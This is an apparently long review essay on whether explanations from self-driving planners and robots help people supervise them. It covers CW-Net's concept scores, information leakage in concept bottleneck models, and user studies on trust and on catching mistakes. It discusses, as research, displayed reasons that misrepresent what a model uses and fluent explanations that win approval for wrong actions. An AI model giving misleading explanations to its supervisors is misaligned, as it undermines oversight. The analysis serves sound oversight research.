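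The test car also ran its planner's output through Lab2Car, a program that turns an experimental planner's output into a path that a real car can safely drive. *Lab2Car* (2024) compares this to training wheels and acknowledges that the program can mask unsafe behaviour. This is sensible protection for the people on the track, but it makes the planner's reasons a less reliable explanation of what the car does, because the concepts explain only the planner and good driving may come from Lab2Car.

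The simplest remedy would be to show the supervisor which part of the car is in control. A message such as "emergency braking; the planner had chosen to continue" would have explained why the car stopped for the cyclist better than any concept score, and would have been far easier to notice than a percentage that failed to rise. The car already has this information, because the safety system has to detect a problem with the planned path before overruling it.

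### What else a concept score may contain

Even within the planner, a concept score may not mean what its label suggests. CW-Net builds on concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then decide based on those predictions. Such models often store extra information in the concept scores, a problem researchers call leakage.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a biopsy, such as the grade of the tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that. During training, it can learn to shift its score for tumour grade slightly when it detects signs of spread, and its final stage can learn to react to the shift. A doctor would see the score the model used but misunderstand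 what it stood for. Correcting the grade by hand could then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

In a car, the score for "Approaching stopped vehicle" might be 0.71 on a straight road and 0.74 on a bend, and the reward layer might treat the two scores differently. Someone reading the screen would take both to mean that the system was fairly confident it was approaching a stopped vehicle.

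Information theory gives an exact definition. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) states that a concept leaks information about the task when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true label of the concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it and Y is the correct answer to the task. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A leaking score therefore reveals more about the right decision than a perfectly accurate label would.

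CW-Net has several of the features that Parisini and colleagues associate with leakage. It uses graded scores instead of yes-or-no values. Its classifier and reward layer are trained together, which rewards the classifier for passing on any information that helps to choose the path. Its list of concepts is also surely incomplete, because a few types of scene cannot capture everything that matters in choosing among many paths.

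The preprint's results also suggest leakage. The classifier's mean accuracy was 54%, yet CW-Net's path ranking was 94% to 95% accurate. If the final layer relied only on what the labels mean, such frequent classification errors should have lowered the ranking accuracy more. Leakage is a likely explanation, but there are other possibilities. The reward layer might depend mainly on the few concepts that the classifier recognises well, or confusing two concepts might do no harm when both call for slowing down.

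The labels describe types of scene, but CW-Net has to choose among paths within one scene. If each score contained only the scene's label, every path would have the same scores and the reward layer would have no basis for choosing. The scores must therefore also contain information about the individual path, which is another reason to doubt that the labels fully describe them.

Some of this is harmless, since one path may pass closer to a parked car than another and so get a different score for "Close to another vehicle". The tags that Phan-Minh and colleagues attached to their recordings, which match CW-Net's first set of concepts, also include "stopped", "slow", "left" and "right". These describe the car's own movement, so they naturally vary from path to path. But they make poor reasons, because "stopped" describes a stop without explaining it.

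The near-identical driving performance does not answer this objection. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect performance. A planner that leaked most of the original network's information through its concept scores would also drive within 1% of the original.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that could settle the matter. Researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training examples, so that the labels have no relation to the images, and then retrain the model. If it still makes good decisions, it must be using information other than the meaning of the labels. In the paper's tests for this leakage, one type of model leaked strongly because its final layer used continuous concept scores, as CW-Net's does, while the paper's own model showed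 no sign of leakage. Engineers could test CW-Net by shuffling the scene labels, retraining the two new layers and measuring how often the network still picks the original planner's path.

An easier test would not require retraining the planner. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compares how well a second program can predict the answer from a model's graded scores and from a coarser version of them, and treats the difference as information lost in the coarser version. Engineers could similarly round each of CW-Net's scores to "present" or "absent" and count how often CW-Net then chose a different path or could not choose one.

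The most direct test is to change a score by hand. As the car approaches the phantom vehicle, an engineer could set "Approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and see whether the planner keeps the car moving. Parisini and colleagues regard a model's performance after such changes as the only robust sign that people can interpret it. In the road tests, the researchers instead changed the scene by removing the cone or moving the car. Those tests are more convincing to a safety driver, but they can't separate the effect of the named concept from the effect of other information in its score.

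Removing the leakage might make the car drive worse. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that some models perform substantially worse when their final stage can use only the named concepts. The same could happen to CW-Net, and explaining its decisions in plain concepts would then reduce its performance by more than 1%.

The claim of causal faithfulness therefore holds in a narrow sense. At least in the main design, the numbers on the screen are inputs to the planner's choice, which can't be assumed of the reasons a driving model writes out. The evidence that the words beside the numbers accurately describe what the numbers represent is much weaker.

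### Predicting the car and stopping it in time

In the preprint's online study, 120 people followed the events of the three road cases. One group received CW-Net's explanation, and the other received a generic one. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief, for example that the car had stopped because of the cone.

The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 without it. The difference was 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is very large for a study of this kind. It shows that the explanations can correct a wrong belief. But a large difference is unsurprising, because the people who saw the explanation had just read a specific alternative to that belief and the control group had not.

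The researchers dropped a fourth case because the concept on the screen turned out not to have caused the car's behaviour. Participants who saw that explanation had still shifted their views towards it, as they had with the correct ones. The ratings therefore could not show whether participants understood the car better or were just willing to believe its display. The explanations in the other three cases were useful because the researchers had already checked them.

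Participants had to do more in the studies in the *Nature* version. According to The Rundown, one online study tested how well nine Motional experts and 30 other people could anticipate the car's behaviour. A separate study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and analysed data from 99 people after excluding those who failed attention checks. The explanations improved predictions, including those of surprising events in the larger study. Zewe also reports a significant improvement.

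Langley and colleagues suggest prediction as a harder test of understanding, and a persuasive but false explanation should fail it. Comparing the explanations with speed and steering readings is also fairer than comparing them with a generic message, since those readings give people some idea of what a car will do next. However, a person was driving when the public-road recordings were made, so the planner's concepts could not have caused the car's movements. The study therefore cannot show that the explanations were faithful. A score for a stopped vehicle might help people predict braking simply because human drivers also brake for stopped vehicles.

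Neither result shows that a safety driver would step in soon enough. In the cone case, the concept score peaked only shortly before the car stopped. A driver would have to look at the screen, read a percentage, decide whether it made sense and then act. At 10 metres per second, the car travels 10 metres for each second this takes. According to The Rundown, the researchers' project page acknowledges that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a display in a production car would have to avoid distracting them. The effect on crashes remains unknown.

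The cyclist test suggests a more realistic use. Over several runs, the driver noticed that the score stayed low and began later runs at a lower speed, rather than braking in response to the score. An explanation that arrives too late for one stop can still change how a person supervises the next, provided the same fault recurs and the person is watching the display.

The project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. Zewe reports that the researchers could extend it to more concepts and try other ways of training it. More concepts would make the planner less likely to encode hidden information in the existing scores, but the driver would have more percentages to read.

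## What explanations do to people's trust

The CW-Net studies tested whether explanations help people predict what a car will do. Most experiments on robots that explain themselves measure trust instead. Their results depend on when the robot explains, what form the explanation takes and how the researchers measure trust.

### Asking people and watching them

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, asked people who had ridden in a simulated self-driving car to rate it from 1 to 7 on qualities such as competence, predictability and dependability. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, asked separately about a robot's ability, benevolence and integrity, because these can change independently; a wrong turn, for example, may make a robot seem less able but no less honest.

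A questionnaire at the end of a session gives one number for the whole experience. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, also interrupted people nine times during a game to ask, "How much do you trust your robot companion now?" Repeated questions can reveal a sudden loss of trust and a slow recovery, though they may make people think about trust more than they otherwise would.

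Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, measured behaviour as well, using the idea of neglect tolerance. The term originally meant how well a robot keeps working when nobody attends to it. They use it to mean a supervisor's willingness to do other work while the robot acts alone. Ideally, the supervisor's neglect tolerance should match the robot's. If a robot needs help about once an hour, a supervisor who checks it every minute is wasting time, and one who ignores it all day is relying on it too much.

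To measure how closely people monitor a robot, Rosenthal and Carter had them play a video game while supervising one. People who keep looking up at the robot play more slowly or lose more often, so good play suggests that a person is leaving the robot alone. This is an indirect measure of trust, since people may also look at a robot just because it is new to them.

### Before or after the action

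At the University of Michigan, Du and colleagues had 32 people take four automated drives in a simulator, each lasting six to eight minutes. On every drive, the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing its route or pulling over for a police vehicle. On one drive, it explained nothing. On another, it spoke a short reason, such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down," seven seconds before it acted. On a third, it gave the reason within a second after acting. On the remaining drive, it gave the reason in advance and asked the driver to approve or reject the action.

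People trusted the car significantly more when it explained before acting and did not ask for approval than in any of the other drives. But the average of the trust ratings for explaining before and explaining after did not differ significantly from the rating for the silent drive (p = 0.48; the usual threshold is 0.05). Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between any of the drives.

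The drive with a veto is especially relevant to the principle because it gave people the most control. They rated that car as less trustworthy and less intelligent than the one that explained and then acted. Du and colleagues suggest that drivers may have taken a request for permission as a sign that the car didn't know what to do. Yet when the same people ranked the four drives by trust, the two cars ranked about equally. A designer who wanted only the highest trust rating would remove the veto, even though allowing a veto is the main reason for explaining in advance.

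Each type of drive in the experiment had its own set of events, which weakens all these comparisons. The silent drive included a swerving vehicle, while the drive with advance explanations included an oversized one. If a swerving vehicle is more alarming, some of the difference in trust may come from the traffic. People also could not take over the car, so the study measured their attitude toward it but not whether they would rely on it.

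Earlier car studies fit the same pattern. Du and colleagues list three studies from 2015 to 2017 in which explanations given before the car acted improved trust or acceptance. In a 2018 study they also list, an explanation given after the car had asked the driver to take over did not raise trust. In the 2015 study, people felt best about a car that told them only why it was acting, but drove most safely when it also told them what it was doing.

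LeMasurier (2024) found a similar advantage outside cars. People trusted a robot that predicted problems and explained them in advance more than one that explained failures afterwards, and they found the advance explanations easier to understand. However, a robot that can predict problems is also more capable, so people may have been responding to that ability as well as to the timing of the explanations.

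Even if timing is the cause, a car cannot always explain early. It can announce a change of route seven seconds ahead, but it cannot give that much notice before braking for a child who has just run into the road.

In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI* (human-robot interaction), a study from Naples, Nair, Rossi and Rossi say they are interested in explanations that come before a robot's actions. However, the captions in their videos appeared while the robot was moving, so the study is less informative about timing than its aims suggest. They recruited 85 people online and analysed the answers of the 58 who passed quality checks. Participants watched a robot fold or move cloth, put shuffled clips of the task in the right order and answered questions about what the robot intended. The combined score ran from 0 to 8.

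| Captions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.63 |
| Short | 7.19 |
| Detailed | 5.75 |
| Short, only for unexpected actions | 5.95 |
| Detailed, only for unexpected actions | 6.73 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and some groups had ten people or fewer. The score also measures how well people could follow the robot, not how much they trusted it. The captions named actions, such as "Folding the cloth", without giving reasons, so even a clear result would have been weak evidence about the kind of explanation the principle requires.

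### With and without an explanation

Rosenthal and Carter's experiment tested whether a single explanation makes a supervisor more willing to leave a robot alone. Sixty people each watched a toy robot called Cozmo cross three large, colourful maps, taking about a minute each time. On two of the three trips, the robot entered a type of square that counted as an error, such as a comet on the map of space. Participants had to press a button when they saw an error, while also playing Snake, a game in which the player steers a growing line around the screen without hitting the walls. Half of them also heard the experiment's only explanation, which was that Cozmo's program was meant to avoid those squares.

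Overall, the explanation had no significant effect on how people played or how much they said they trusted the robot. On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys and lost the game less often, which suggests they were watching the robot less. This difference was gone by the third map. The change across maps was significant for both measures, but the differences on individual maps were not, so the evidence for an early benefit is modest.

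If the benefit is real, the explanation saved people a minute or two of getting used to the robot. A safety driver who spends months in the same car would hardly notice the difference, but it could matter more to a nurse who meets a new hospital robot mid-shift.

The robot's errors affected people's trust much more than the explanation did. After a trip with an error, people rated the robot as less dependable, reliable and trustworthy, whether or not they had heard the explanation.

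Javaid and Estivill-Castro (2021), in *Explanations from a Robotic Partner Build Trust on the Robot's Decisions*, obtained a more positive result with a humanoid robot that plays dominoes. In their study of 63 people, the robot and a human partner played against two other humans. Players cannot see even their partner's tiles, so a partner's sensible move can look strange.

Players' trust in the robot increased significantly with explanations of its moves. The robot estimates who holds each tile, starting with a probability of 1/4 for each of the four players. After seeing its own tiles, it gives each of the other three players a probability of 1/3 of holding any tile it lacks, and it updates these probabilities as people play or pass. To choose a move, it treats the likely hands as certain and searches ahead. A separate program turns the record of this reasoning into sentences, which usually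 contrast the robot's move with the alternatives.

The two experiments differ in what the explanation added. Cozmo's supervisors already knew which squares to report and could easily guess that the robot was supposed to avoid them. The domino players depended on choices whose reasons they could not see until the robot explained them. The robot also drew its explanations from the data behind each decision, as Scheutz and colleagues' robots did, so the extra trust had some basis. But a bad move at dominoes does little harm, and people may be less willing to trust a robot's reasons when an error could hurt someone.

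### Text, symbols and live displays

In *A tale of two explanations* (2019), Edmonds, Gao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, taught a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. It learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove that recorded their hand positions and the forces they used. A symbolic planner learned which sequences of steps, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, open a bottle. A haptic model used the forces on the robot's gripper to predict the next step. The robot worked best when it combined the two.

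The researchers then showed 150 people videos of the robot at work. Two of them describe the results in *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves*, in Smithsonian magazine. One group saw only the video. Other groups also saw the planner's steps as they happened, a display of the forces, both displays, or a text summary after the robot had finished. People trusted the robot most when they saw both displays, and the steps contributed more than the forces. The text summary produced no more trust than the video alone.

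This result may not count against explanations in ordinary language, because the summary had other disadvantages. It came too late to help anyone follow the action. In the researchers' example, it listed how many times the robot had pushed and twisted the cap, which viewers had just seen, and gave no reason for either movement. The display of steps also used words such as "push" and "twist". The experiment therefore compared live, detailed information with a late recap, rather than pictures with language. A sentence such as "I am pushing the cap because it did not turn" might have done better.

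The force readings helped the robot open bottles but did relatively little to increase people's trust. Choosing explanations by how much people like them can therefore be risky. If the robot misread the forces, a display that showed only its steps could still reassure people without showing the source of the problem.

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, also tested a live display, but measured understanding instead of trust. Their small tracked robot roams an enclosure and looks for people. Its planner chooses among six goals in order of priority, including avoiding obstacles, detecting a human and sleeping to save its battery. The display highlights the active goals. In one experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot, about half with the display. In another, 55 visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself. They described in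 their own words what it was doing and why, and the researchers scored the accuracy of their answers.

With the display, the average score rose from 1.86 to 3.39 out of 6 for the video, and from 1.89 to 3.52 for the real robot. People's opinions of their own understanding were a poor guide to these scores. In the video experiment, 68% of those without the display and 74% of those with it said they understood the robot's objective, which was not a significant difference. Some people remained badly mistaken, including one participant with a degree in science or a related subject who thought the robot might be mapping the area so that it could throw something into a bucket.

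Language models now make it easy for a robot to talk about its plans as it moves. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to produce the speech of a four-legged guide robot for blind people. The model receives a list of obstacles detected by the robot's camera and, in some versions, the planned route. It is instructed to reply in eight words or fewer, and a speaker on the robot plays the reply.

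Twelve people followed the robot along a hallway six times. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. One version of the robot mentioned only obstacles and spoke roughly every three seconds. Another spoke at the same rate but mentioned both obstacles and the route. The third also mentioned both, but used a longer history of camera images and spoke every two seconds.

The version that covered both at the slower rate scored highest for trust, averaging 3.81 out of 5, compared with 3.49 for the more talkative one. This difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.063), though people were significantly more satisfied with the slower version's explanations. The robot talked on every walk that people rated, so the study cannot show whether explanations raised trust.

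People's trust in the robot had a correlation of 0.95 with their satisfaction with its explanations. Young and colleagues conclude that better explanations are critical for trust. They may be right, but people rated trust and satisfaction on the same form after each walk, so someone who enjoyed the walk may have given high marks for everything.

Sighted participants found the more frequent comments excessive, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report this. Two people are too few to settle the question, but averaging over a mostly sighted group could easily lead to the wrong setting for the robot's intended users. Mazzola and colleagues warn that explanations from language models can be wordy enough to disrupt an interaction, and recommend combining speech with nonverbal and graphical signals. Blind people would need some of those signals through touch, which Young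 and colleagues plan to add.

### Refusals, detours and failures

A robot with more autonomy will sometimes act without being asked or refuse a request. Webb and colleagues studied a refusal in a firefighting game. Each of 38 players searched a burning building with a robot and needed its help to put out some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot declined to come because it was helping someone else leave the building, out of the player's sight. Half the players received only the message "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. In both versions, the robot became available again after 30 seconds.

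Players rated their trust from 1 to 10.

| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| The reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to prevent the initial loss of trust, but trust recovered almost completely afterwards. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal at first and judge it more calmly later. Anyone who measured trust only in the first moments would have concluded that the explanation was almost useless.

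A longer questionnaire before and after the game gave a weaker result. Trust fell by 6.35 points among players who got no reason (p = 0.047) and by 5.79 points among those who did (p = 0.090). The two falls are nearly equal, but Webb and colleagues count them as further support because only the first was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The explanation seems to have helped on some individual questions, such as whether the robot has integrity and acts as part of the team, but to have made little difference to the total.

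It is also unclear how much of the recovery came from receiving a reason. "I'm busy" is a curt reply to someone facing a fire, and a polite refusal with no reason might have done better. The reason was also admirable, and players might have been less forgiving if the robot had said it was saving its battery.

In the study by Kox and colleagues, from the Dutch research organisation TNO and two universities, the robot changed the plan instead of refusing. Eighty-two people each followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission to collect supplies. They first practised a route over a bridge, but on the real mission the robot left that route early. It told half the participants that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up, and told the other half nothing. Some participants then learned that the shortcut had worked and that they were two minutes early. The rest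 learned that the mission had failed because the riverbed had not fully dried and quicksand had blocked the way.

When the robot changed course silently, trust fell. When it explained the change, trust stayed steady, and just after the turn it was 1.2 points higher on a 7-point scale than for the silent robot. By the end, this advantage had shrunk to 0.8 points, and people who had succeeded trusted the robot 1.6 points more than people who had failed. The explanations did not increase people's workload or make them worse at counting suspicious barrels along the way.

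The talking robot had also given spoken updates during the practice run, when everything went to plan, and these did not raise trust. This suggests that its voice was not the main cause of the later difference, although the silent robot never spoke. It also suggests that a robot can save its explanations for when it does something people don't expect, which would give them less to listen to.

A robot can also try to recover trust without giving reasons. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested a robot that responded to its errors on construction-style tasks with facial expressions and sounds. People felt better about the interaction, but their belief in the robot's reliability only partly recovered. Pessimistic participants cared more about whether the robot visibly corrected the mistake. After as few as two errors, people became less willing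 to give the robot more work, and the paper proposes that robots automatically ask for human confirmation after repeated errors. That would protect people better than an apology because it reduces the robot's autonomy until someone has checked it.

### When trust rises but reliability does not

Higher trust is good only if the robot deserves it. Suppose people rate their trust in a reliable robot at 5 out of 7 and in an unreliable one at 4, and a manager lets a robot work alone once its rating passes 4.5. If explanations raise both ratings by one point, the manager will let both robots work alone. A study that tested only the reliable robot would miss this problem and report the higher rating as a success.

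To find out whether explanations improve calibration, researchers need to vary the robot's reliability as well as its explanations, and then calculate

improvement = (trust in the reliable robot − trust in the unreliable robot, with explanations) − (the same difference without explanations)

In the example, this is (6 − 5) − (5 − 4) = 0. The explanations increased trust without helping people tell the robots apart.

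Nobody can do this calculation for the Michigan study, because the car always acted reasonably. The researchers had also told people that it could drive safely on its own. The higher trust was probably deserved, and it would help where people distrust a good car and watch it needlessly. But a car that gave equally smooth reasons for bad decisions might have gained just as much trust. The firefighting game has the same limitation. The robot's reason was true, but players could not check it, so an invented one would presumably have worked as well.

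Kox and colleagues come closer to testing whether explanations help people match their trust to a robot's reliability, because they varied whether the mission succeeded. The gap in trust between success and failure was about the same with or without an explanation, so explanations did not measurably help. People whose mission failed also learned that the robot's stated reason was wrong, yet the robot that gave it kept much of its advantage in trust over the silent one. However, one mission is a poor measure of reliability, since a sensible decision can turn out badly, and groups of about 20 people may be too small to reveal a modest effect.

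Rosenthal and Carter found limited evidence that explanations can help people judge a robot. People who had heard which squares Cozmo was meant to avoid were significantly more likely to call it malfunctioning after a trip with an error than after one without. The difference was not significant among people who had not heard this. The explanation may have given people a standard for judging the robot, but the effect appeared on only one of many questions and needs to be replicated.

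People responded both to how definite the guide robot sounded and to whether what it said was true. The two blind or visually impaired participants said its definite wording made them trust it, and one remarked that "it wasn't guessing". But the versions that described the route sometimes announced turns that did not exist. Participants also reported more trust when the robot did what it had just announced, and one was less satisfied after its words and movements did not match. To separate the two influences, researchers could have the robot announce some false turns on a safe course, in equally definite words, and measure how far trust falls.

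## Whether explanations help people catch a robot's mistakes

A person overseeing a robot has to allow good actions and stop bad ones. Trust questionnaires don't measure how well people do either, and a single score for correct decisions can hide a failure to stop bad actions.

### Counting approvals and stops

Suppose a hospital robot proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of them bad. A nurse reviews them all twice, once without explanations and once with them, and approves or stops each action.

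| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions stopped | 30 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Good actions stopped | 95 of 950 | 38 of 950 |
| Correct decisions | 885 | 934 |
| Bad actions let through | 20 | 28 |

With explanations, the nurse makes 49 more correct decisions but lets eight more bad actions through. The total improves because good actions are 19 times as common as bad ones, so the drop in needless stops is larger than the rise in missed bad actions. A nurse who approved everything without looking would miss every bad action but make even more correct decisions, 950 in total.

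Whether the explanations are worth having depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If letting a bad action through does as much harm as c needless stops, the total harm is 20c + 95 without explanations and 28c + 38 with them. The explanations reduce it only when c is below 57/8, or about 7. That may be the case when the bad action is delivering a lunch tray late, but hardly when it is delivering the wrong medicine.

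Psychologists use a measure called d′ to separate the ability to tell good from bad from a general readiness to say yes:

d′ = z(share of bad actions stopped) − z(share of good actions stopped)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The nurse's d′ barely changes, from 1.54 without explanations to 1.60 with them. The nurse has mainly become more willing to approve.

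### A scouting robot with a faulty camera

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports the most encouraging robot experiment. In an online simulation, each participant went on three missions to search eight buildings in a town. A robot scanned each building first and reported whether it seemed safe. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took about 30 seconds. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the simulation, and the team had to start the search again.

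The researchers made six versions of the robot, varying its ability and its explanations, and analysed data from 140 people who each worked with one version. The high-ability robot was always right. The low-ability robot had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe. Some robots gave only their verdict. Others added a confidence level, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or listed what each sensor had detected. A program filled in these sentences from the probabilities and observations the robot used to decide.

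For the low-ability robot, both kinds of explanation helped a great deal.

| Explanation | Trust (1–7) | Followed the robot | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Observations | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |

All the improvements over no explanation were statistically significant except those in how often people followed the robot.

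The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how many of the robot's mistakes people caught. The robot was wrong 16.7% of the time, and every decision either followed its verdict or went against it, so

wrong verdicts followed = (robot's errors + verdicts followed − correct decisions) / 2

Without explanations, people accepted a wrong verdict in (16.7 + 74.2 − 71.9) / 2, or 9.5%, of all decisions, so they rejected about 43% of the wrong verdicts. They rejected about 72% when shown confidence levels and about 66% when shown observations. They also overruled about 22% of correct verdicts without explanations, but only about 4% with confidence levels and 9% with observations. These figures are approximate because restarted missions may have changed how often people met each error. Even so, explanations seem to have helped people both reject wrong verdicts and accept correct ones, unlike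 the nurse.

The explanations worked because they contained signs of the robot's errors. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might pick up an unfriendly conversation, and the conflict lowered the robot's confidence. If only the camera had been able to detect gunmen, the robot's confidence would have stayed high and its explanation would have repeated the mistake. Each time participants entered a building, they also found out whether the robot had been right, so they could learn how reliable it was when it reported 78% confidence.

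With the high-ability robot, explanations had no significant effect on how often people made correct decisions. The rate was 93.4% without explanations, 93.0% with observations and 87.8% with confidence levels. The lower rate with confidence levels may be due to chance, but people could plausibly overrule a robot needlessly if it is always right but reports some uncertainty.

The trust ratings were misleading. Without explanations, people rated the high-ability robot 2.08 points above the low-ability one. With confidence levels, the gap was 0.03 points, as if people could no longer tell the two apart, yet their decisions with the low-ability robot had improved greatly. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the low-ability robot more because its explanations made it more useful. They were more concerned that people who saw only confidence levels felt they understood how the robot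 made decisions, even though they could not have known that its camera needed repair.

Other robot studies had mixed results. *Transparency in HRI* (Nesset, Robb and colleagues, 2021) studied a robot that assessed people arriving at a hospital with suspected Covid-19. How the robot's errors affected trust depended on how transparent the interaction was, and people made better-informed decisions about their health when transparency was high. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a healthcare robot for families contradicted a person's memory. Participants tended to trust the robot too much, following its recommendation and assuming that the person had forgotten something, whether its transparency was high or low.

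### Why people approve wrong answers

Overreliance means accepting a robot's action when it is wrong. One explanation is that people take fluent reasons as a sign of competence. A colleague who gives a clear, detailed reason has usually thought about the problem. A language model can write equally clear reasons for right and wrong answers, so clarity is a less reliable sign of competence. Most recent experiments on this study AI on a screen, where researchers can control exactly when the system is wrong.

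The experiment closest to the nurse example is in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). In it, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from an AI model that was right 75% of the time. Explanations increased how often people followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not help them reject wrong advice. People rejected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

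Overall accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, which the researchers count as a benefit. It probably is one for prices, where both kinds of error are about equally bad. But the four groups were right only 62% to 67% of the time, while someone who accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time. As with the nurse, people could raise their score by accepting more advice, without judging it any better.

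In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation. They gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems that most could not solve, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group had 25 people, who earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
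|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and his co-authors conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Someone overseeing a robot would then make fewer needless stops without letting through more mistakes. The larger problem is that people in every group accepted about half of the wrong answers. Each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so differences of a few points between groups are weak evidence.

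People were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. They said 83% of the time that the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though a second language model, which had not produced the answers, wrote those arguments. The figure for the first model's own text was 56.5%. When people found the full reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

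These arguments still contained facts about the problem. A purer test would use an explanation that gives no reason beyond the choice itself, such as "I am going to the pantry because it is the best option". If people approved more bad trips after reading it than after reading nothing, then any explanation, even an empty one, would be enough to persuade them.

The evidence on longer explanations is mixed. People who read the full reasoning text, which was much longer than the summary, accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones. However, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people tended to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. A longer text contains more material that could reveal a mistake, but only to someone who reads it critically.

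*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people notice mistakes in a model's reasoning. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the researchers had put flaws in its reasoning. Those who agreed and trusted more detected fewer flaws. If a nurse already expects a robot to take the lift, a bad reason for taking it may go unnoticed. This would do little harm on that trip, but the nurse would miss a warning about how the robot chooses its routes.

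### Approving a written plan

Approving an AI agent's plan is similar to approving a robot's next errand. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with a software agent on six tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were good and three were flawed.

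Among the people who could not edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the plan. Averaged over the tasks, these people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the good ones. Reading the plans apparently did not help them tell flawed plans from good ones.

Some of this trust was reasonable, because a flawed plan could still produce the right result. The plan for paying the credit card bill was imperfect, but the agent paid it correctly 78% of the time when it worked without help. Trust in the currency plan is harder to justify. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the tutorial had explained that the agent could carry out only one action per step. When no one edited the plan, the task failed every time, yet 80% to 89% of people trusted the plan.

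Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate of the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also made unnecessary changes to the three good plans, lowering their average quality from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 out of 5. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

People did somewhat better when they reviewed actions as the agent carried them out. In a travel task, the plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Letting people approve or correct each step raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%. People reviewing a plan cannot see a mistake the agent has yet to make, such as a hospital robot picking up the wrong box of medicine.

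The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old language model, so its mistakes may not resemble those of current systems. Its plans also gave few reasons for the steps they listed. But better writing would not necessarily help. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a small exploratory study, found signs that having a model refine its plans increased people's trust without making them better at judging the plans.

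### When checking is cheap

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments used the wrong kind. Participants in the exam study could not check the answers, so they had to judge them by the text alone. An explanation should help when it points to something a person can check with less effort than redoing the work. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's ability to verify a claim predicted their reliance better than explanations did.

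A check is worth making when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, q is the chance that the check would reveal it, L is the loss it would prevent and c is the cost of checking. Suppose one in 20 of a household robot's trips to the pantry is a mistake that wastes two minutes, and a check always reveals it. Checking then saves six seconds per trip on average. If the robot says there is no drink in the refrigerator, a person standing nearby can open the door and look in five seconds, which is just worth it. If it says only that it has considered the options carefully, the person would have to search both places, which is not.

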